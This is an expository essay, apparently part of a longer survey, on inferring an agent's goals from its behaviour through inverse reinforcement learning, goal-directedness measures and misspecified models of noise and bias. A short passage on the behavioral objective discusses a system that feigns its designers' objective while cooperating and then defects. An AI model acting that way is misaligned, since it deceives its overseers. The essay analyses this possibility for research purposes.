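One could also look for an agent's limits inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model navigating to a goal in a two-dimensional grid. They compared its moves with optimal policies across different grid sizes and obstacle densities, and examined its internal activity. The model encoded a coarse map with its own approximate position and that of the goal, and its actions were broadly consistent with this map. If the map is slightly wrong, a move that looks like a detour on the real grid may be sensible on the map. An observer who had only the real grid and assumed optimality would have to invent a reason for the agent to like the detour. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests need to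 be supplemented by this kind of internal examination.

### Bricks and bottle caps

The optimal model also has difficulty with things that have no goals at all, such as bricks and bottle caps. For these, Hubinger and colleagues suggest, the behavioral objective may just pay 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. In a Markov decision process, this is the reward function of 0 and −1 that Lazzati and colleagues mention, with 1 added throughout:

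R(s, a) = 1 if a is the action that π takes in state s, and 0 otherwise

No policy can earn more than 1 per step, and π earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Any departure from π loses a point at that step, so if π is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for every policy in every environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal, and that a deterministic policy can be made the only optimal one.

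For the formal version, Hubinger and colleagues cite a page of a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, who wanted to show that a reward function for good behaviour exists in principle. Leike and colleagues took the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which an agent behaves as its users intend, and defined a function that gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to the set. As long as the set isn't empty, an optimal agent will stay inside it. Replacing these histories with those of a bottle cap produces a reward function for being a bottle cap.

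The construction doesn't work if rewards can depend only on states. Suppose a passage connects the café and the library, and the agent keeps walking back and forth between them, although it could stay in either. If one building had a higher reward than the other, the agent would do better to stay there. So with rewards on states, the walking is optimal only if l = c, and then everything else the agent could do in the two buildings is also optimal. A reward of 1 for each walk through the passage makes walking back and forth the only optimal behaviour in the two buildings.

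Even rewards on actions are not enough for an agent with memory. If the agent always spends three steps in the café before moving to the library for good, it takes different actions in the same state at different times. A reward for state-action pairs can make this behavior optimal only if the agent is indifferent about when to leave. The reward has to depend on the history to single out leaving on the fourth step.

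A definition could therefore exclude the bottle-cap objective by allowing rewards on states only. This is only a partial safeguard, because the observer also chooses what counts as a state. If she includes the agent's last action in the state, a reward function on states can again reward the agent for whatever it does. The restriction would also exclude some reasonable objectives, such as walking for enjoyment.

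### Is the behavioral objective enough?

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a system that is actually an optimiser is more likely to have a meaningful behavioral objective, because it searches for outputs that score well on its mesa-objective. The forum commenter who compared such systems to a tree seeking sunlight was relying on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. On this view, it does not matter whether the tree works out where to put its leaves or evolution did so beforehand.

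The commenter's example from machine learning was a DQN, a network trained to estimate the value of each action in a video game. It picks the action with the highest estimate, without planning ahead. It still behaves as if it were trying to get a high score, and will keep doing so in new situations as long as its estimates stay accurate. But a system that plans may become unpredictable in new situations if its internal model of the world is wrong there. So the mesa-objective isn't always the better guide to future behaviour.

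The author who replied wasn't sure that the DQN was a counterexample, because picking the highest of several estimates is itself a rudimentary search. He argued that the planner with a bad model rather supported the paper's view, since anyone who knew how the system worked could expect that failure. But he conceded that the distinction was less help than another commenter had suggested in describing a system that pretends to share its designers' objective while pursuing its own, because playing along for a while and then defecting is fully consistent with a behavioral objective of maximising paperclips.

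That concession depends on how much behaviour the observer can see. If perfect inverse reinforcement learning is applied to what the system does after it defects as well, the behavioural objective can be paperclips. If it is applied only to the period of cooperation, both objectives fit the behaviour, and the definition doesn't favour either.

Dennett's criterion at least gives the right result for the bottle cap, whose objective only restates its behaviour and so doesn't help to predict it. It also gives the right result for a constant reward, which predicts nothing because it fits any behaviour. Using the criterion in a definition requires a way to measure how much an objective helps with prediction.

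### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, measure it by competition. One explanation treats a system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with some unknown error rate. Each explanation is an average over many particular rules or goals. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the device and agent explanations give to the observed actions, and the two start out equally likely, then

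P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Explaining a system as an agent with a goal has an advantage over explaining it as a device when the goal predicts different actions in different circumstances. With their formulas, a system that turns right at the junction ten times in a row has a 50% probability of being an agent, because "turn right" and "go to the library" predict the same actions. If the buildings change places for five of the ten trials and the system always ends up in the library, the device explanation needs one rule for each arrangement and gives the behaviour a probability of 1/36, while the agent explanation needs only one goal and gives it 1/11. The probability that the system is an agent rises to 77%.

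Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled the system either as a device that could react only to its last move and what was directly in front of it, or as an agent whose goal could be to reach any one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the system's behaviour under each explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation.

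| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

In the slow trip to the balloon, an observer who assumed optimality would have had to find a reward that explained the 30 wasted steps. If the observer instead allows for an unknown error rate, the agent explanation is still favoured by about 100,000 to 1. The system that switched balloons counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change. With a fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation.

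The bottle-cap objective does not affect these results because the only goals on the list are the balloons. Orseau and colleagues also consider a general version that allows every computable goal and treats goals with shorter descriptions as more probable. There the problem returns in some form. They warn that if devices are penalized for long computations, and any device can also be described as an agent, then everything may look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of a goal's description twice. This may well work, but it is a stipulation, and a different penalty could change whether the same system counts as an agent.

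### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the question of whether a system is an agent with one of degree. Inverse reinforcement learning asks which goal a system is pursuing, and they ask how far it makes sense to see the system as pursuing a given goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

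The sum runs over the system's decisions. D is the action it takes, s is the information it has, and n is the number of options. U is the utility function (the goal) in question. The candidates π′ include the most random policy that reaches each possible level of expected utility under U, so they cover every degree of competence. In a Markov decision process, they are softmax policies with no fixed value of β. The formula subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from the accuracy of the candidate that best predicts the system's actions.

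Their example is a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best candidate also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predicted probability is −0.50. Guessing between two directions gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. By the same calculation, an agent that turns right 90% of the time scores 0.37 for the goal of reaching the library, whereas the optimal model would rule that goal out.

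A constant utility function always scores zero, because every policy reaches the same utility under it and the only candidate policy is therefore the one that acts at random. Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. Oddly, this makes a mouse that always runs away from cheese just as goal-directed towards it as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues say that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

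MacDermott and colleagues avoid the bottle-cap objective by choosing what the utility function may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, and the class of functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They say it therefore wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A researcher can instead define utility over states alone, or penalise complicated utility functions. Either way, the researcher has to choose, and they accept that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables.

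Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a measure can't be objective and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. They point out that in a grid without cheese, every mouse scores zero for wanting cheese, which is also the highest score any behaviour could get there. The measure therefore can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. They also ask how one could separate the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time. These are fair objections to a measure of what a system really wants. They are less damaging to a definition of what it appears to want, although such a definition would have to name the model and variables it uses.

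The question about tennis arises in practice in experiments by MacDermott and colleagues. Their agent must cross a 4 by 10 grid from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time. The policy's score for the reward function it was optimal for fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier task gives less evidence of deliberate effort. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function over states that gave the highest score, and this score stayed between 32 and 36. With the larger goals, the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its behaviour better.

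In the other experiment, they made the agent choose at random some of the time. With a 10% rate of random choices, it scored 2.4 for the environment's reward function, but the network found a utility function for which it scored 26.1. At 50%, the two scores were 0.20 and 2.9. An observer who took the highest-scoring utility function as the agent's objective would therefore have picked the wrong one, even though the measure was designed to allow for imperfect agents. The likely reason is that softmax policies rarely make serious mistakes, while an agent that errs at random is just as likely to err where a mistake would be serious.

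## If the agent is assumed to be noisy, and the noise model is wrong

An observer who assumes optimality has to treat an agent that turns right 90% of the time like one that tosses a coin, since she concludes in both cases that l = c. The noisy models let her read something into the frequencies. A Boltzmann-rational agent turns right rather than left with odds of exp(9β(l − c)) to 1. Odds of 9 to 1 therefore mean that

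9β(l − c) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197

With β = 1, l − c is about 0.244. The same calculation gives 0.51 for an agent that turns right 99% of the time and 1.02 for one that turns right 99.99% of the time. Under the noisy model, turning left only once in ten thousand times is therefore evidence of a strong preference for turning right, whereas under the optimal model it implied that the agent had no preference.

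### The temperature sets the scale

These figures depend on β, which the observer assumed. If β is 2, the agent that turns right 90% of the time has an l − c of only 0.122, because its behaviour fixes only the product β(l − c). Compared with that agent, one that turns right 99% of the time may prefer the library about twice as strongly, or it may have the same preference and a β about twice as large.

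The scale of the reward doesn't affect which road is better, but it matters when the reward changes by an amount the observer already knows. Suppose the café starts paying its visitors, which adds 0.2 per step to c. An observer who assumed β = 1 now expects the agent to turn right 60% of the time, while one who assumed β = 2 expects 20%. They could find out who is right by watching the agent, but only because they know how much the payment is worth to it. Without a reward of known size, a definition based on the Boltzmann-rational model must either stipulate β or treat reward functions that differ only in scale as the same answer.

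### When a wrong model does no harm

No model of an agent is likely to be exactly right, so it matters which errors the inference can survive. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this as a kind of robustness. The observer believes that the agent turns rewards into policies by a function f, but it really does so by another function, g. She sees g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and with unlimited data she settles on some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). Given a standard for when two reward functions are equivalent, f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold, which Skalse and Abate set out separately in their later paper:

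1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g are different functions.

The first condition requires that whatever the observer settles on be equivalent to the truth. If she assumes β = 1 and the agent has β = 2, her estimate of l − c is always twice the true value, so she ranks the two roads correctly and the condition holds.

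The second condition ensures that she never observes behaviour her model rules out. An agent that always turns right would violate this condition under the Boltzmann-rational model. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to respond by giving a very low probability to the action the agent never takes, in which case one could drop the condition.

The third condition requires the model to give a good enough answer when it is correct. If the first condition holds, the third can fail only for policies that the agent never produces, so it excludes little besides odd cases. The fourth requires only that there is an error to be robust to.

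Skalse and Abate derive a test from this definition. A model f that satisfies the third condition is robust to g exactly when g is the same as replacing each reward function with an equivalent one and then applying f. The agent with β = 2 passes because it acts like an agent with β = 1 whose rewards have all been doubled.

The test also shows that a model can contain errors and still meet the standard only if the policy carries more information than the standard requires, because only the surplus can be wrong without doing harm. If two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they are equivalent, there is no surplus, and every error matters. Skalse and Abate also prove that if the agent's behaviour doesn't contain enough information to identify the right class of reward functions, using a wrong model won't make it identifiable.

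### What the three models tolerate

The results depend on whether the observer needs only the optimal policies to be right or the ordering of all policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ordering right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ordering is uncertain even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β |
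| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong α, and others that have no simple description | A wrong α |

Under the optimal model, a policy that shows all the optimal actions in each state contains exactly the information the weaker standard requires, so there is no extra information to lose. The Boltzmann-rational model does much better by the weaker standard. At the junction with three roads, the library is worth 3 per step, the café 2 and the park 1. Suppose the agent takes the best road 90% of the time and otherwise picks any of the three at random. It then goes to the library 93.3% of the time and to each of the others 3.3% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that the library is best, but will wrongly infer that the café and the park are equally good.

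Maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality aren't interchangeable either. In the library example, the agent chooses at every step between reading and daydreaming, daydreaming is worth nothing, and everything in the café is worth 1. If reading is worth 1.5, a maximal causal entropy agent with α = 10 turns left, towards the café, 55% of the time, because it expects to daydream for nearly half its time in the library. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the café is the better place, even though an agent that always read would do better in the library. So a definition has to specify which kind of noise the agent has.

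### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Each of these models also includes a discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three is robust to an error in either, even if the observer needs only the optimal policies to be right. The proof covers any model in which behaviour doesn't change under potential shaping or under reward changes that preserve each action's expected reward. They expect most natural models to meet this condition.

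To see why, suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Consider a bonus of 900 for entering the café, followed by a charge of 100 for every further step there. Discounted at 0.9, the charges add up to

100 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 900

which cancels the bonus exactly. This is potential shaping with a potential of 1,000 in the café and zero elsewhere. The observer can add the bonus and the charges to any candidate reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts, so nothing she sees can rule them out.

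Suppose the agent's real discount factor is 0.89. The charges then add up to 100 × 0.89 / 0.11, or about 809, leaving the café with a surplus of 91. If the true rewards are l = 2 and c = 1, the library road is worth only 8 more than the café road, so an observer who had settled on a candidate with these payments would recommend the café. Payments ten times as large would make the surplus ten times as large, so the error in the reward has no limit, however small the error in the discount factor.

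Errors in the transition probabilities cause the same problem. Suppose the observer thinks an icy road leads to the library 80% of the time and into a ditch otherwise. A reward of 1,000 for reaching the library and a penalty of 4,000 for landing in the ditch then cancel out in expectation. If the road really leads to the library 79% of the time, the expected loss is 50.

These reward functions look contrived, and the theorem shows only that the observer has no guarantee of choosing well, not that she will choose badly. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, she could even avoid a bad choice within this environment by picking the reward function that gives zero to the most frequent action in each state and a penalty to every other action, because this makes the same actions best whatever the discount factor. But such a reward function is little more than a restatement of the agent's behaviour.

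Delayed rewards also cause errors with more ordinary reward functions. A reward that arrives after 100 steps keeps 37% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 and 13% at 0.98. An observer who assumes the wrong one of these two factors will misjudge, by a factor of almost three, how large a delayed reward the agent needs to give up an immediate one.

Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting quite surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They note an exception for reward functions that reward only a single transition, where the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. In 2023 they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ordering of policies, and left the question for later work. In their later paper, they use STARC distance to measure the size of errors, and report that even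 mild errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Evidence that small errors can stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their setting, a list of numbers θ describes the reward function, and the observer chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under her model of the agent. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ, and the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and the one the model gives it. If an agent turns right 90% of the time and the model predicts 75%, the divergence is 0.072.

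Hong and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, when actions are continuous, for any finite set of observations there is an agent whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but for which the error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs an agent that follows the model except in tiny intervals around the actions already observed, where it is far more likely to act than the model predicts. They consider this unlikely in practice, since the agent's bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. The intervals must also contain very little total probability, so such an agent would hardly ever produce those data. The theorem is therefore of little concern for a procedure with unlimited data.

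Their second theorem gives a bound:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence at the true θ

Such a bound can be derived by comparing how well the true θ and the inferred θ fit the data. The inferred θ fits at least as well as the true one, but on average no version of the model can fit better than the agent's real policy. The inferred θ can therefore improve on the true θ's fit by no more than the divergence. If the fit falls steeply enough on both sides of its peak, two values of θ that fit almost equally well must be close together. The constant c measures this steepness, and the requirement that c be positive is called strong log-concavity.

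At the junction, θ can be l − c. Suppose the observer assumes β = 1 and the agent, which turns right 90% of the time, has β = 2. She infers 0.244 instead of 0.122, a squared error of 0.015. If she knows in advance that l − c lies between −0.3 and 0.3, c is about 4.8 for her model and the bound is 0.03, which is informative. If she knows only that it lies between −1 and 1, c drops to 0.01 and the bound rises to 14.5, although no squared error could exceed 4. Near the ends of this range the agent almost always turns the same way, so changing the reward barely affects the fit. (Hong and colleagues require the condition of the agent's real policy as well, which makes c smaller still.)

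Log-concavity can also fail. It implies, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as θ grows, it cannot become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They then tested whether errors stay small in practice. In three 8-by-4 grids, the agent could earn 3 at a distant goal or 1 at a nearer waypoint, lava could trap it, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The observer had to infer only the reward at the goal. Some simulated agents underestimated the risk of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. In the video game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had stopped training early. Leike and colleagues coined the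 term "reward-result gap" for similar agents. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this human policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. They saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a severe error in the inferred reward.

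Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by Euclidean distance, and they constructed the STARC distances because of its defects. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have, and that strong log-concavity is a condition that is hard to interpret and may not be plausible. The criticisms are reasonable, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. The objection to Euclidean distance matters less in the experiments, where an error in θ is the distance between two landing pads or the difference between two rewards for the same goal.

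The assumption of a unique answer seems more important, and it probably explains why the two groups reach such different conclusions about discounting. When the only unknown is the reward at the goal, the observer can't add a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for staying there. Hong and colleagues' experiments therefore show that errors can stay small when the observer already knows the reward function except for one number. Someone trying to identify a trained system's behavioral objective doesn't start with that knowledge.

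### Several poor demonstrators instead of one good one

Another approach is to limit how much the agent's mistakes reduce its return, without describing the mistakes themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several imperfect agents, or demonstrators, that share a true reward function. Someone declares an upper bound ε on each demonstrator's loss, which is the best possible return minus the return the demonstrator gets. A reward function is feasible if every demonstrator's loss under that function is within its bound.

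The agent that turns right 90% of the time loses 0.9(l − c) if the library is better and 8.1(c − l) if the café is better. With ε = 0.9, the observer can infer that l − c lies between about −0.11 and 1. With ε = 0.09, the range shrinks to between about −0.01 and 0.1, which excludes the true difference if it is 0.244. Kim and colleagues therefore have to assume that the declared bounds never exclude a reward function they want to recover. They also require all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, because without a fixed scale one could shrink the rewards until every demonstrator met its bound.

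Each new demonstrator can only remove candidate rewards. The aim is to approximate the feasible reward set of an unobserved optimal agent. Kim and colleagues prove that, under every remaining candidate, the optimal agent's loss is at most the distance between its behaviour and some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour, plus the average of the demonstrators' bounds, weighted by that mixture. This guarantee is useful if the demonstrators are nearly optimal, at least in combination.

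A further theorem doesn't need good demonstrators. It rests on the fact that a demonstrator's loss under a wrong reward function is the sum of three terms:

- the optimal agent's loss under the wrong reward function
- the demonstrator's loss under a correct reward function
- the change in the optimal agent's lead over the demonstrator when one moves from the correct function to the wrong one

Suppose the optimal agent loses more than δ under the wrong function, the demonstrator's loss under the correct function is within δ of its bound, and the lead grows. The total then exceeds the bound, which rules out the wrong function. If at least one demonstrator rules out each such function, the optimal agent loses at most δ under any remaining candidate. The demonstrators can all be poor, but their losses must be known almost exactly, because a loose bound rules out very little.

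Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that carried an agent to another square. Demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know. In one series, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, different from the others'. For comparison, Kim and colleagues fitted a maximal causal entropy model with an inverse temperature of 1 to the same data. The table gives the optimal agent's loss under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 random maps.

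| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Bounds on loss | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Noise model | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Bounds on loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Noise model | 0.564 | 0.550 |

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made a dummy call whenever the problem needed another. They measured how often the trained model preferred a perfect solution to one that might contain a single wrong call. A constant reward would score 0.5. The new method scored 0.637 with one demonstrator and 0.752 with five, while the noise model averaged 0.323.

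The noise model did worse than chance because it treated the most common calls as the best ones. At any step that needs a particular tool, four of the five demonstrators make the same kind of mistake. The Boltzmann-rational model's tolerance depended on the best actions being the most likely, and these shared mistakes violate that condition.

The comparison makes the new method look slightly better than it is. The feasible set always contains a constant reward function, so Kim and colleagues add a selection rule that favours reward functions under which the demonstrators clearly outperform a poor baseline policy. They also offer no principled way to find the bounds. When the bounds are unknown, they suggest tuning them, starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance.

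### Can a definition say "approximately optimal"?

A definition can specify "approximately optimal" by bounding the agent's loss, without saying what form its mistakes take. The bound needs a unit, such as a share of the range between the best and worst possible returns. The agent that turns right 90% of the time loses 10% of this range if the library is better and 90% if the café is better. If the definition allows a loss of up to 20% and excludes reward functions under which all policies are equally good, the observer can infer that l > c without a value for β or an account of why the agent sometimes turns left.

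She can't infer how much greater l is than c. Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 gives l − c = 0.244. But an agent that always prefers the library and picks a road at random 20% of the time also turns right 90% of the time, and then l − c could be any positive number. To get one answer from the frequencies, the definition has to specify the form of the error. If it specifies only the size, it has to allow a set of reward functions as the answer, and it still has to specify the discount factor and transition probabilities.

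Nobody can measure how far a trained system falls short of its own objective without knowing that objective. Designers can measure how far it falls short of the reward function they trained it on, and so work out how large a bound they would need to keep that function in the feasible set. They would still have to decide whether a shortfall of that size is more likely to come from incompetence or from a different objective.

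## If the agent may be biased in unknown ways

When the observer doesn't know how an agent is biased, it is harder to tell incompetence from a different objective. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later than he did and overestimated it. Most people would choose the first explanation because they know people tend to underestimate how long things take. A model that allows only for random noise lacks this information, so it can't choose between the two explanations.

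### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward function. A planner is the same kind of function as the behavioural model f, but the observer doesn't know the agent's planner, whereas she assumed f. She sees only the agent's policy π. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with π if p(R) = π.

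Suppose the agent at the junction always turns right. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the road with the highest value | l = 1, c = 0 |
| Takes the road with the lowest value | l = −1, c = 0 |
| Turns right whatever the rewards are | l = c = 0 |

More observations won't help the observer determine whether the agent wants or dislikes the library. If the buildings change places and the agent still goes to the library, the maximiser and the minimiser both still fit. The habit of turning right no longer fits, but the observer can replace it with a habit of going to the library. In general, a planner can ignore its reward function and return whatever policy the agent follows. So for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, and behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

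Armstrong and Mindermann add a bound on the damage, which they take from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Suppose somebody has to choose a policy on the agent's behalf without knowing R, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. Whatever policy π she chooses,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

where Reg(π, R) is the value that π loses, under R, compared with the best policy. To see why, take the reward function under which the gap between the best and worst policies is widest. Whatever π loses under this function and whatever it loses under the negative of the function add up to the whole gap, so one of the two losses must be at least half of it. At the junction the widest gap is 18, between l = 1, c = −1 and its reverse. Choosing the library risks losing all 18, and tossing a coin loses 9 in either case.

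### The argument that simplicity doesn't help

Results like this are common in machine learning, and researchers usually get round them by giving simpler explanations a higher prior probability. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that "it maximises, and it likes the library" is generally no simpler than its rivals. They measure simplicity by the Kolmogorov complexity of the planner and reward function together, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of both.

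The length depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the pair one hopes to find, and every other pair could need a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which a few operations need only short programs. These include applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into a planner that always returns it, turning a policy into a reward function that pays 1 for following it, and reversing signs. They call a language c-reasonable if the combinations of operations they need add at most c to the length of any pair. (This c is unrelated to the café's reward.)

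The next step shows that some degenerate pairs are almost as short as any pair can be. Take the shortest pair that fits the agent's behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of these:

- a planner that always returns this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for following the policy
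- a planner that takes whichever action pays least at once, with a reward of −1 for following the policy

Each is at most c longer than the shortest compatible pair. The second contains the bottle-cap objective, and the third is its mirror image.

The last premise is that the pair people would consider reasonable is much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and give three arguments. First, a reasonable account of a person has to give the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. Picking out one reasonable account therefore takes information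 that isn't in the behaviour. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates wants from errors.

If all three premises hold, an observer who prefers simple explanations will choose a degenerate pair over the reasonable one.

A separate result holds without the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and making the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds at most c to the length. So a pair in which the agent wants something is about as simple as one in which it wants the opposite.

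### How secure are the premises?

The argument from disagreement seems to show only that specifying one particular reasonable account takes extra information. But an observer who would accept any reasonable account needs just the shortest one, which could be much shorter than the rest.

The conjecture is also about people, and it may fail for simpler agents. If an agent goes to the library in each of a thousand towns with different street plans, the shortest description of its behaviour is probably a route-finding program with "library" as the destination. The fixed-habit explanation is "ignore the reward and do what a route-finder heading for the library would do", which contains the natural explanation plus a few extra instructions. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves the probability, so ten extra bits would favour the natural explanation by about 1,000 to 1. Simplicity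 might therefore rule out the fixed habit for an artificial system with a compact goal and a standard way of pursuing it.

Description length is a less reliable guide to the sign of the reward. "Maximise, with 1 for the library" and "minimise, with −1 for the library" may differ in length by a single character, and which is shorter depends on whether the language records rewards or costs.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't fix the argument for simplicity either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding running time, since a planner that checks every action against a reward for following the policy has to run the policy once for each action. But the fixed habit with zero reward runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the bottle-cap objective, and limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the zero reward. Requiring the planner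 and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a new pair could combine the fixed habit in some states with the bottle-cap objective in the others.

### Unlimited data and other evidence

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by asking what the inferred goals are for. His "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought this problem remained wide open.

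He argued that a perfectly accurate model of a person allows a machine to imitate the person but not to do better. To do better, the machine also needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines what it should do differently. A model that wrongly divides behaviour into wants and mistakes may predict that behaviour just as well as a correct one, so accuracy can't be the test. He doubted that studying the brain would produce a principled answer, since the best candidate for what the brain optimises would probably be reproductive success, which isn't the objective anyone wants to recover. He thought the approach worked in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and simple models of error are about right, but not for designing a city.

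Armstrong and Mindermann see some hope for solving the problem, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since no amount of observation could have settled these judgements, people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small number will be enough to infer the rest from data.

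In the junction example, one such assumption is that the agent plans the same way on similar tasks. Suppose the observer knows from another source that the agent likes warmth, and sees it choose a warm room over a cold one. She can then rule out the minimiser, and if the agent uses the same planner at the junction, a right turn is evidence that it likes the library.

The agent's internal workings are another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives. If Alice's program calculates her chances from the cards and calls when they exceed 50%, she seems to want money. If it estimates them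 from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below 50%, she seems to want him to win.

This inference relies on the program's variables meaning what their names suggest. The parts of a brain or a neural network have no such names, so the observer first has to work out what each part represents. If she succeeds, she finds something closer to a mesa-objective than to a behavioral objective, because the evidence no longer comes from behavior alone.

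### Models with named biases

One can list the biases an agent might have instead of allowing every planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

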